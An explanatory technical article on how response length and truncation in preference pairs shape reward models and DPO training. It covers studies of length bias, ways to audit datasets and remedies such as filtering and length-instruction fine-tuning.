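# Truncation and response length in preference pairs: what they do to learned preferences

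## How models learn from preference pairs, and where length comes in

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which someone has marked as better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these pairs and use them to turn a model that continues text into one whose answers people like. The length of the responses can interfere with this in two ways. Training software usually cuts off text beyond a maximum length, which may remove the part that made one response better. The better response is also, more often than not, the longer one, so a model can learn to favour longer responses even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

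### Pairs, labels and tokens

Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 1* of a course on this kind of training. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones, and the other says little more than "it's basically just physics". An annotator picks the first, so it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected one.

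The annotator need not be a person. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), hired people compared 64,832 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets, only one of which has labels from hired annotators. Another takes its labels from upvotes on Stack Exchange, and the third comes from a model that was told, for instance, to be unhelpful when it wrote the rejected response. Today, as Lambert notes, AI judge models do much of the labelling. These are language models that decide which of two responses is better.

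Human labels are noisy even when the labellers are careful. In the summarization project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. A label also records only which response the labeller preferred, not why, so the model has to learn from thousands of labels what the preferred responses have in common.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write a response, it assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the prompt and the text so far, adds one token, and repeats. A special end-of-sequence token (EOS) marks the response as finished. The EOS is part of the response, and the model has to learn when to produce it. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens allowed per sequence in training, usually counting the prompt and response together. Truncation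 shortens a sequence that exceeds this budget, normally by removing its end, including the EOS.

### From labels to a score

Most methods rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that it beats a rival is its strength divided by the sum of the two. If *r* stands for the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

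$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 gives even odds, a margin of 1 gives the chosen response a 73% chance, and a margin of 2 gives it 88%. Only the margin matters: adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

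A reward model is a network that produces *r*. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs by taking a language model that could already summarize, adding a layer that outputs a single number, and training the whole network to minimize −log σ(margin), averaged over the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives code for the usual implementation, in which the added layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last non-padding token, normally the EOS. The state at that token can reflect the entire response. After truncation, the layer uses the state at whatever token is now last.

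The language model then trains against the reward model. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Early work mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

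The Bradley-Terry formula does not restrict what a score may depend on. People's preferences have many dimensions, and the procedure leaves them "squashed into one number", as *Lecture 8* of the same course puts it. If the number of tokens in a response helps predict the labels, the score can depend partly on that number.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from a known result. For any reward function, the language model that best trades reward against drift gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where β sets the price of drifting. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The two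 responses in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels out of the margin. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\right)\right], \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen (winning) response and *y_l* the rejected (losing) one. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole response *y*. π_ref is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. The default is 0.1 in Hugging Face's open-source implementation, according to its *DPO Trainer* documentation.

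Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid, written r̂, is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. At the first step of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Training then pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, hardest on the pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. According to Hugging Face, most of the margin between the two rewards typically comes from pushing the rejected response's probability down.

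Length enters through the probability of a whole response. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it out, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

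|*y*| is the number of tokens in the response, *y_t* the token at position *t*, and *y_{<t}* everything before it. With β at 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled since the start of training adds about 0.07 to the reward. A token that truncation has removed adds nothing, because it has no term in the sum. A long response has more terms than a short one, which is one suspected reason why DPO tends to lengthen answers.

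### Two ways for length to mislead

Suppose a visitor asks the way to the station and gets two sets of directions. The first nine turns are the same, but at the tenth, one set goes left to the station and the other goes right to the river. The visitor prefers the set that leads to the station. If we cut both sets off after the eighth turn, the remaining texts are identical, but one is still labeled "better" and the other "worse". The model always gives identical texts the same reward, so it can't learn anything from this pair.

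The two responses in a real pair can start with the same words. In a coding example that Hugging Face shows in shortened form, both begin "Here is an example of a nested loop in Python", so the difference between the good program and the bad one comes later. By default, Hugging Face's software keeps the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence and discards the rest.

The number of sequences a length limit truncates depends on the data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the Tülu 2 family of open models, reports counts for a set of 326,154 training examples. A limit of 2,048 tokens truncated 63,900 of them, about a fifth, and a limit of 8,192 truncated 20. These examples were single demonstrations for ordinary fine-tuning, where truncation loses only the end of a text, but truncating a preference pair can also remove the reason for its label.

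The other problem arises even when no response is truncated. On a cookery site where readers pick the better of two answers, for example, the longer answer might win six times in ten because it more often gives the oven temperature. A model trained on those choices could learn to check for the temperature, or it could learn to prefer longer answers, which is far easier and also agrees with the readers most of the time. A model that learns to prefer length will pad its reply even when someone asks how long to boil an egg. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, always picking the longer response would match the label in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs.

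A preference for longer answers can be justified, as it was with the fuller recipe, which was better. Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality warrants. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with a separate measure of quality.

Stiennon and colleagues ran one such test. They asked people to improve existing summaries, then had other people and their larger reward model choose between the original and edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred the edited version 88.6% of the time and the model preferred it 89.2% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the model did so only 66.0% of the time. That ten-point gap between the model and people is length bias in the strict sense. The twelve-point drop in people's own preference for shorter edits is harder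 to interpret, because the longer edits may have added missing information or the judges may have been slightly swayed by length.

### What the early work found

The summarization researchers tried to prevent problems with length by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their models still learned to write longer summaries within the remaining range. When the researchers adjusted for length statistically, people's preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, though people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for roughly a third of that model's advantage over one trained only to imitate human summaries. This kind of adjustment removes the real benefit of covering more of the post along with any bias toward length, so it may understate the improvement.

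Length accounted for a larger share of the reward gain in chat and question answering. Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on their three datasets. Average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (answers to open-ended questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange questions, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogue). They then grouped the outputs by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin, where length is nearly constant. The gain within bins was 53% of the total gain on Stack Exchange, 27% on RLCD, and 2% on WebGPT.

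The WebGPT figure is unreliable because outputs from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few bins allowed a fair comparison. In a run with a stronger penalty for drift, which lengthened the outputs much less, the figure was 15%. The Stack Exchange result is probably too favorable, since its outputs were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow. Even so, on two of the three datasets most of the reward gain came with extra length.

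The same researchers then threw the reward model away and rewarded nothing except closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, which were themselves language models, compared the results with the starting model:

| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
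| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The last column suggests that the annotators weren't judging by length alone. Picking the longest of eight ordinary samples gave longer text than the length-only training did on WebGPT and RLCD, but it won far less often. Training towards a length must have changed the writing in other ways too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drift ruled out repetition, so the model filled the space with description. Even so, the reward models had learned from tens of thousands of labels and did no better than a reward based only on length.

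Preferring the longer response matches only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, yet length came to dominate the reward model's scores. In the finished model, the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt averaged 0.72. The course of training partly explains this, because length was easier to learn than much of what else determined the labels. For most pairs, the model's margin stayed near zero throughout training. It became confident mainly on pairs where the longer response had won, and most of its confident errors were on pairs where the shorter one had won.

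Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, reported the same tendency that month in reward models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, with weaker correlations, between 0.18 and 0.39. They argued that the added length did not bring a matching increase in helpful information. Their clearest evidence comes from a side experiment in which PPO produced summaries with an average length of 51 with the penalty for drift and 220 without it. Removing the penalty also lowered the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 58% to 42%.

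The findings above concern reward models and PPO, but answers can also grow longer under DPO, which uses neither. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find data and settings that made DPO work. Tülu 2 was among the first models to result. Ivison and colleagues compared each Tülu 2 model before and after DPO on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. Average answer length grew by 15% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 37% for the 13-billion one and 40% for the 70-billion one, while win rates against a fixed baseline rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points. The smallest model had the smallest increase in length but the largest gain in win rate, which suggests that length doesn't explain the whole improvement, although the largest model began at 86.6% and had less room to rise.

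## Measuring and reducing the length gap in the data

If a model gives longer answers after training, the cause can be the training method, the data, or both. The data is easier to check because a developer needs only the preference pairs and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and can run the check before training.

### Auditing the pairs

The audit begins with the token length of both responses in every pair. It should use the tokenizer of the model that will train on the data, and leave out the prompt, which the two responses share. The count has to come before truncation, because two responses cut to the same limit would look equally long. (The same counts later show how many pairs a token budget would truncate.)

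Next comes the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 pairs the chosen response is longer in 6,200, shorter in 3,500 and equally long in 300. The share is 62%. A rule that always picks the longer response gets those 6,200 pairs right and has to guess on the 300 ties, where it will be right about half the time:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{6{,}200 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 300}{10{,}000} = 63.5\%$$

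Random guessing would score 50%. The result is close to the highest of the three figures from Singhal and colleagues, whose reward models learned to score responses largely by length.

Neither number measures how much longer the chosen responses are. To find that, the developer subtracts the rejected length from the chosen length in every pair and takes percentiles of the differences. If the 50th percentile is 5 tokens and the 90th is 600, most pairs are well matched in length and a minority account for nearly all of the gap, which an average would not show.

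The rule's accuracy is also worth computing separately for pairs with a large length difference, because almost every pair differs at least a little. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that the two responses differ in word count in 99.5% of comparisons in MultiPref, a set of preference judgments. It therefore counts a response as longer only if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. In MultiPref, 58.7% of the judgments meet this threshold, and the longer response is preferred in 73% of those.

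The last step is to repeat the calculation for each domain. If half of a dataset is chat, where the longer response wins 70% of the time, and half is math, where it wins 30%, the overall accuracy is 50% and the dataset appears to have no length bias. But a language model can easily tell a chat message from a math problem, so it can learn to write long answers in chat and short answers in math.

Any filtering done after the length gap has been reduced can widen it again. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports an audit of a pool of pairs called Human-155k, in which the chosen response is the shorter one 40.3% of the time. The audit also covers smaller datasets selected from the pool by data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example affects a model. In the tenth of the pairs selected by one such method, TracIn, the chosen response was shorter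 80.6% of the time, compared with 57.2% for influence functions, 45.3% for TRAK and 39.9% for a random tenth. TracIn has no explicit length criterion, yet the pool leaned towards long answers and the pairs it selected leaned heavily towards short ones. The audit doesn't establish whether this skew harmed the models trained on the selected pairs.

### Length gaps in real datasets

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compared response lengths in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that chosen responses were generally longer. The gap varies a great deal and is tiny in Anthropic's dialogue data, where *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, with most of the differences close to zero.

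Datasets in which language models write the responses can have much larger gaps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI and the two kinds of preference pairs used to train its chat version. For one kind, several models answered each prompt and a GPT judge model scored the answers. The other kind, known as delta learning, was made without a judge. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected response. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the delta-learning pairs, the figure was 564 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gap to judges, which tend to prefer longer responses, and to large models, which write longer ones.

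Drawing both responses from a single model seems to narrow the gap. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, measured the normalized length difference of a pair:

$$\frac{\big|\,|y_w| - |y_l|\,\big|}{\max(|y_w|, |y_l|)}$$

A pair with responses of 300 and 160 tokens has a relative length difference of 0.467. That is close to the average of 0.465 for UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of answers from many different models. Pan and colleagues sampled six new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train. A reward model scored the six, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the new pair. The average difference fell to 0.296 for pairs from a Llama 3.2 model and 0.224 for pairs from a Qwen2.5 model. At 0.224, a response of 300 tokens would be paired with one of about 233.

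The formula takes the absolute difference, so these averages show the size of the gap but not its direction. The longer response could be the preferred one in every resampled pair without changing the average. Pan and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap may explain why an objective with length normalization beat DPO on the original pairs but not on the resampled ones, but they also trained different models on the two kinds of data.

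### When two models write every pair

Delta learning is attractive because it is cheap, but it has a weakness that more data cannot fix. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider any feature *f* that a response either has (1) or lacks (0), such as containing bullet points or running past 300 tokens. They ask how well that feature alone predicts the label:

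$$\text{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big)$$

This is the scoring rule from the audit, with half credit for ties. Let *p_w* be how often the model that writes the chosen responses produces the feature, and *p_l* how often the other model does. Then

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,p_w - p_l\,\big|$$

The proof goes through the possible combinations. Suppose the large model writes more than 300 tokens 80% of the time and the small one does so 30% of the time. The rule is right in the 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs where only the chosen response passes 300 tokens. Both responses pass it in 24% of pairs and neither does in 14%, so 38% of pairs are ties. Guessing gets half of these right, which adds 19 points. The total is 75%, which matches the formula. The formula takes the absolute value because the rule is reversed for features that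 the rejected model produces more often.

Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently, but their formula doesn't need this. If a hard prompt makes both models write at length, ties become more common, but the chance that only the chosen response has the feature still exceeds the chance that only the rejected one does by exactly *p_w* − *p_l*. However, the formula treats length as a yes-or-no feature, which ignores the exact token counts. If one model always writes ten tokens more than the other, a 300-token threshold is nearly useless, while comparing the two lengths gives the right answer every time.

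The gap between the two frequencies belongs to the pair of models, so it is the same in a thousand pairs as in a million. It also exists separately in every domain, where it can be larger than the overall figure suggests. To see how large it gets in practice, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing dataset, which the Olmo team had built with many models and a judge, and had five different pairs of models answer them. Lengths are in characters:

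| Who wrote the responses | Median difference | Chosen is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2: 27B chosen, 9B rejected | 723 | 87.0% |
| Qwen3: 32B chosen, 0.6B rejected | 524 | 81.5% |
| Qwen3: 4B chosen, 0.6B rejected | 510 | 81.7% |
| Many models, ranked by a judge (original data) | 64 | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2: 7B chosen, 1B rejected | 0 | 47.7% |
| OLMo 2: 32B chosen, 1B rejected | −8 | 43.8% |

A model could correctly predict more than 80% of the labels in the Qwen and Gemma pairs from length alone. The OLMo pairs have almost no length gap because those models happen to write equally long answers.

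The OLMo pairs were still poor training data. When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the original dataset, its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. Training on the five single-pair datasets lowered the score by an average of 0.14 points, and the two OLMo pairs did worse than that average. Something other than length must have affected the results, especially since the training objective already included length normalization.

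They suspected formatting, so they recorded 11 stylistic features of answers to grade-school math problems, such as bold text, bullet points and the symbols that mark a final answer, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell chosen from rejected responses. The classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time on one dataset and 100% of the time on another. The language models seem to have learned such signals too. During training, they came to assign the higher implicit reward to the chosen response far more often on single-pair data than on the original data, yet the single-pair data improved their benchmark results less.

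This evidence is indirect because Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, which would be hard to do across a large and varied dataset. Another possible explanation is that a judge can notice when the smaller model has given the better answer, whereas delta learning still labels that answer as rejected.

The result also conflicts with what Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo 3 team found. In their test on a 7-billion-parameter model, delta-learning pairs alone raised the average of nine benchmarks from 51.9 to 57.6, compared with 55.5 for their older judged dataset. Adding the new judged pairs raised it to 60.4. A single pair of generators can therefore work well in some settings, but nobody has yet shown how these differ from the settings where it fails. An audit can at least show when length predicts which response is preferred.

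### How much of the gap is quality?

Some longer responses are preferred because they are better, so if picking the longer response is right 63.5% of the time, not all of the 13.5 points above chance are bias. Hu and colleagues tried to separate bias from quality by treating the quality of a response as the sum of its *desirability* and its *information mass*. Desirability covers qualities like correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measured by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much a text adds given the prompt.

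One experiment varied desirability while holding information mass roughly constant. GPT-4 answered 805 prompts normally and then again under instructions to be biased, illogical, toxic and so on, and GPT-4 as judge compared each new answer with the normal one. Length alone did not help. Answers repeated three times in a row won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, and answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated detail did far worse than the originals.

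In the other experiment, they asked GPT-4 for either concise or detailed answers, without changing anything else. When GPT-4 compared these with normal answers, it preferred the detailed ones 65.8% of the time and the concise ones 16.0% of the time. Human evaluators largely agreed, at 61.6% and 10.8%.

More length helps only up to a point. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same prompts within different word ranges and compared the results with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words:

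| Average length (words) | Win rate against normal answers |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

These experiments make it unlikely that judges reward length alone, and they support the view that part of the length gap in preference data reflects a real preference for fuller answers, but they don't show how large that part is. Conditional entropy rises with word count, so it can't distinguish information the reader needed from information they didn't. Hu and colleagues themselves concluded that a fair comparison should hold length constant, and they built a length-matched benchmark, AdapAlpaca, for this purpose.

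In medicine, adding information to an answer can make it more popular without making it safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, found that the winning responses were systematically longer, and that the models people or judges preferred tended to score worse on the parts of the grading rubric that matter most for safety.

A cleaner test is possible when answers can be checked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school math problems, whose solutions can be stretched to hundreds of words without becoming any more or less correct. Its standard is that extra words alone should never make a wrong answer beat a right one. It does not require all lengths to be treated equally, partly because earlier corrections for length bias often went too far and made models worse. A developer can apply the same idea to a dataset by auditing only pairs in which both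 answers are correct. If the longer answer still wins 70% of the time, correctness can't be the reason, although clarity might be.

For open-ended prompts, the usual substitute is to check the labels against a second judge. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, rescored five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, its scores matched the label in only 70–80% of pairs. A developer could check whether the label picks the longer response unusually often in the mismatched pairs, which would suggest that the labels favor length.

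However, the reward model used as a second opinion may share the bias toward long answers. Hu and colleagues tested the model from that study, FsfairX, and nine others on GPT-4's concise, normal and detailed answers. FsfairX gave them average scores of −1.40, 1.83 and 2.68, and the other nine models ranked them in the same order. Agreement between such a model and the labels is weak evidence that a long answer was better. A few hundred pairs that people have judged carefully, with instructions to ignore padding, would be stronger evidence.

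### Filtering pairs and matching lengths

The simplest remedy is to discard pairs whose responses differ too much in length. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of the model meant for everyday chat, Ettinger and colleagues kept a pair only if its two responses were within 100 tokens of each other. They applied this rule only to the chat and multi-turn data, not to math and code, because longer outputs help on reasoning tasks.

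They settled on the 100-token limit after training on several datasets with different cutoffs and keeping the best checkpoint at each length. To choose among these checkpoints, they plotted benchmark performance against output length and ran "vibe tests", in which they read samples of the models' answers.

Filtering made the model's answers substantially shorter. It also lowered scores on benchmarks that reward long answers, particularly the math tests AIME and MATH. In the vibe tests, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers, and they accepted the lower scores.

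The next training stage, reinforcement learning on chat, math and code, reversed the result. The team started one run from the length-controlled model and another from a model that had scored higher after DPO but had no length control. The length-controlled model improved more steadily on most benchmarks and ended up better overall, while the other showed earlier signs of instability or decline. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model, this happened because each response was limited to about 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. A model that makes the same point in fewer tokens has more left for working out a hard problem.

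That explanation is plausible but untested, and a longer limit might shrink the advantage. How much the filter contributed to the final performance is also unclear. The released 7-billion-parameter model improved from 79.6 to 87.3 on MATH and from 23.5 to 44.3 on AIME 2024 during reinforcement learning, but a model without length control would have improved somewhat too. The finding still matters when choosing a filter, because a comparison made straight after DPO would have favored the wrong model.

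A cap on the length difference limits the size of the gap but not its direction. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example remain after a 100-token cap, and the chosen response is longer in 2,400 of them, shorter in 1,500 and equal in 100. The longer-response rule scores 61.25% with ties counted as half, hardly less than before. The length differences are much smaller, but a developer who wants to remove the pattern would also have to equalize the number of pairs in which the chosen response is longer and the number in which it is shorter.

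The cap can also remove the most useful pairs. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO worked best when the chosen response was much better than the rejected one. When they updated their judged dataset with stronger models, the average score did not improve, apparently because all of the responses were good. The score rose from 55.4 to 57.4 after they made sure to include answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Weak models often write short answers, so a strict length filter is likely to discard many of these high-contrast pairs.

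Matching lengths while building the pairs avoids some of this waste. *Dr. SoW* (2024) describes a pipeline that samples 32 responses to every prompt and makes the highest-scoring one the chosen response. It then applies a length threshold to the others before drawing the rejected response at random. If one candidate is a poor length match, another can replace it, so the prompt can stay in the dataset. This method requires generating new responses, so it can't be applied to a finished dataset with only two responses per prompt.

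### Using more varied generators

When one model writes all the chosen responses, another option is to have several models write both chosen and rejected responses. Curci and colleagues show that for a pool of models, the formula depends on the average difference in how often the chosen and rejected models produce a feature. If a wordy model sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, its contributions cancel. The models have to vary within each domain, because using one pair for math and another for chat would leave a shortcut in both.

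They tested this without a judge. They ranked nine models by benchmark scores, sorted them into three tiers, and for each prompt drew the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. Models in the middle tier therefore appeared on both sides. An earlier attempt used seven models, but three of them wrote only chosen responses and the other four only rejected ones, so consistent differences between the two groups could remain. The table shows the average change in score over seven benchmarks, in points:

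| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Seven generators | Nine generators | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Data from nine generators did better than data from the average single pair for three of the four models, largely because of higher scores on following precise instructions. The improvement is modest, and most of the gap to the judged dataset remains. Variety may not explain all of the improvement, because the nine-model data also differs from the single pairs in which models wrote it and how far apart they were in ability.

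Drawing responses from many different models cannot remove the length gap if better models tend to write longer answers, because the chosen responses will still be longer on average. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for future work.

### Putting the length in the prompt

All of these remedies assume that length should not influence the label. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead start from the observation that most prompts don't say how long the answer should be. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for two sentences or several pages. Their method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), adds a length limit to the prompt and uses that limit to decide which response is better.

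The method first drops pairs whose responses differ by fewer than 10 words, then makes two new pairs from each remaining one. For example, the chosen response might have 180 words and the rejected one 120. In one new pair, the prompt asks for an answer of at most 190 words. Both responses comply, so the label stays the same. In the other, the limit is a random number between 120 and 180, such as 150. The 180-word response exceeds that limit, so the 120-word response becomes the chosen one. If the originally chosen response was the shorter one, both new pairs keep the original label.

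LIFT changes the result of the audit. In the earlier example, the longer response won 6,200 of the 9,700 pairs whose responses differed in length. Ignoring the 10-word threshold, LIFT would turn these into 19,400 new pairs, and the longer response would still win only 6,200, or 32%. The outcome now depends on the length limit in the prompt. When both responses fit the limit, the longer one wins as often as before, and when only one fits, the shorter one always wins. A model has to use the limit to do well, because it will get many of these pairs wrong if it always prefers long answers or always prefers short ones.

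Yuan and colleagues applied LIFT to 3,200 pairs with human rankings, which produced 5,954 new ones, and trained on the old and new pairs together. For testing, they added word limits to the AlpacaEval prompts. A response over the limit lost automatically, and a judge model compared the rest with a baseline that always complied. These are the results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Training | Responses over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
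|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| DPO with LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |

The length penalty made answers shorter in general but didn't teach the model to adjust to a particular length limit. When Yuan and colleagues cut the limits to a tenth of their original size, the plain DPO model broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT model broke fewer than 10%. LIFT's higher win rate is partly due to the scoring, which counts breaking the limit as a loss. On prompts without limits, LIFT did no harm and sometimes helped slightly.

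The gain was smaller for a model that already followed instructions well. Llama 3 8B Instruct exceeded 7.1% of the length limits after ordinary DPO and 3.1% after DPO with LIFT, while its win rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.6%. Its answers grew from 143 words to 161, so LIFT lets users control length but does not necessarily shorten answers.

*Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025) builds on this idea by adding length requirements to preference data and using them to train a reward model that can tell a response's quality from its compliance with the requested length. Precise control is still difficult. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that models often stopped far too early or refused when asked for very long texts, such as a 10,000-word novel. *LARFT* (ICML 2026) attributes this persistent difficulty to models' poor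 ability to judge the length of their own text.

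## What a pair loses when it is cut

Responses that match in length can still both exceed the token budget, and the training software then truncates them. With a budget of 1,024 tokens and a 600-token prompt, 424 tokens are left for each response. If the chosen response has 700 tokens and the rejected one 300, each counting its EOS, the rejected response fits, but the chosen one loses its last 276 tokens, including the EOS. If two 500-token proofs for the same prompt first differ at token 430, both lose their last 76 tokens and become identical.

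Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for its training library, warns that truncation may discard important tokens at the end of a sequence. The formulas for DPO and reward models determine how training uses the tokens that remain. Researchers have measured only some of the effects of truncation, mainly that of missing end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens, and mostly outside DPO, so much of the case against truncation is derived from the formulas.

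### When both responses become identical

If *y* is the 424 tokens that the two proofs share, the DPO margin is r̂(*x*, *y*) − r̂(*x*, *y*), which is 0 whatever the model's parameters are. The loss on this pair therefore stays at −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.693, throughout training.

A margin of zero doesn't by itself prevent learning. Every pair has one at the start of DPO. The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters, shows what is different about the proofs. With *m* for the margin, it is

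$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

At a margin of 0 and a β of 0.1, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.05. In an ordinary pair, the bracket contains two different gradients, so the model changes. For the proofs, the two gradients are the same, so the bracket is zero. A reward model learns nothing from them either, because it gives the identical texts the same score and their gradients cancel.

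This assumes that the model processes both copies identically. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would give them slightly different scores. Hugging Face disables it by default for DPO. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, disabled it for reward models too.

Identical pairs are detectable in the training logs. Hugging Face's accuracy metric counts a pair as correct only if the chosen response has the higher reward, so a tie counts as an error. If 5% of the pairs have become identical, accuracy can't exceed 95%, and the average loss can't fall below 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.035.

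The result changes if the developer adds a supervised loss, which trains the model to imitate the chosen response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, describes adding such a term to DPO with a weight of 0.2. This term uses only the chosen response, so nothing cancels. For the proofs, it would train the model to write the first 424 tokens, which may be good mathematics. But the rejected proof starts with the same 424 tokens, so the model would learn nothing about which proof is better.

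### When the label no longer fits the text

Real proofs rarely match word for word for 424 tokens. For example, the preferred proof might begin "Let *n* be even" and the rejected one "Suppose *n* is even", with an arithmetic error in the rejected proof at token 430. Truncation removes the error but leaves the difference in wording, so the gradients no longer cancel and DPO makes "Let" more likely relative to "Suppose".

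DPO does this with the full pair as well, since it raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response, whether or not that token mattered. But the full pair also contains the error, and over thousands of full pairs, errors appear mostly in rejected proofs, so the model can learn from them. The truncated pairs differ only in wording. If the wording is unrelated to which proof is correct, its effects largely cancel out across pairs and leave label noise, meaning labels that don't match the text the model is trained on. But if a stronger model wrote all the chosen proofs and uses "Let" more often, the effects add up, and the language model learns that style.

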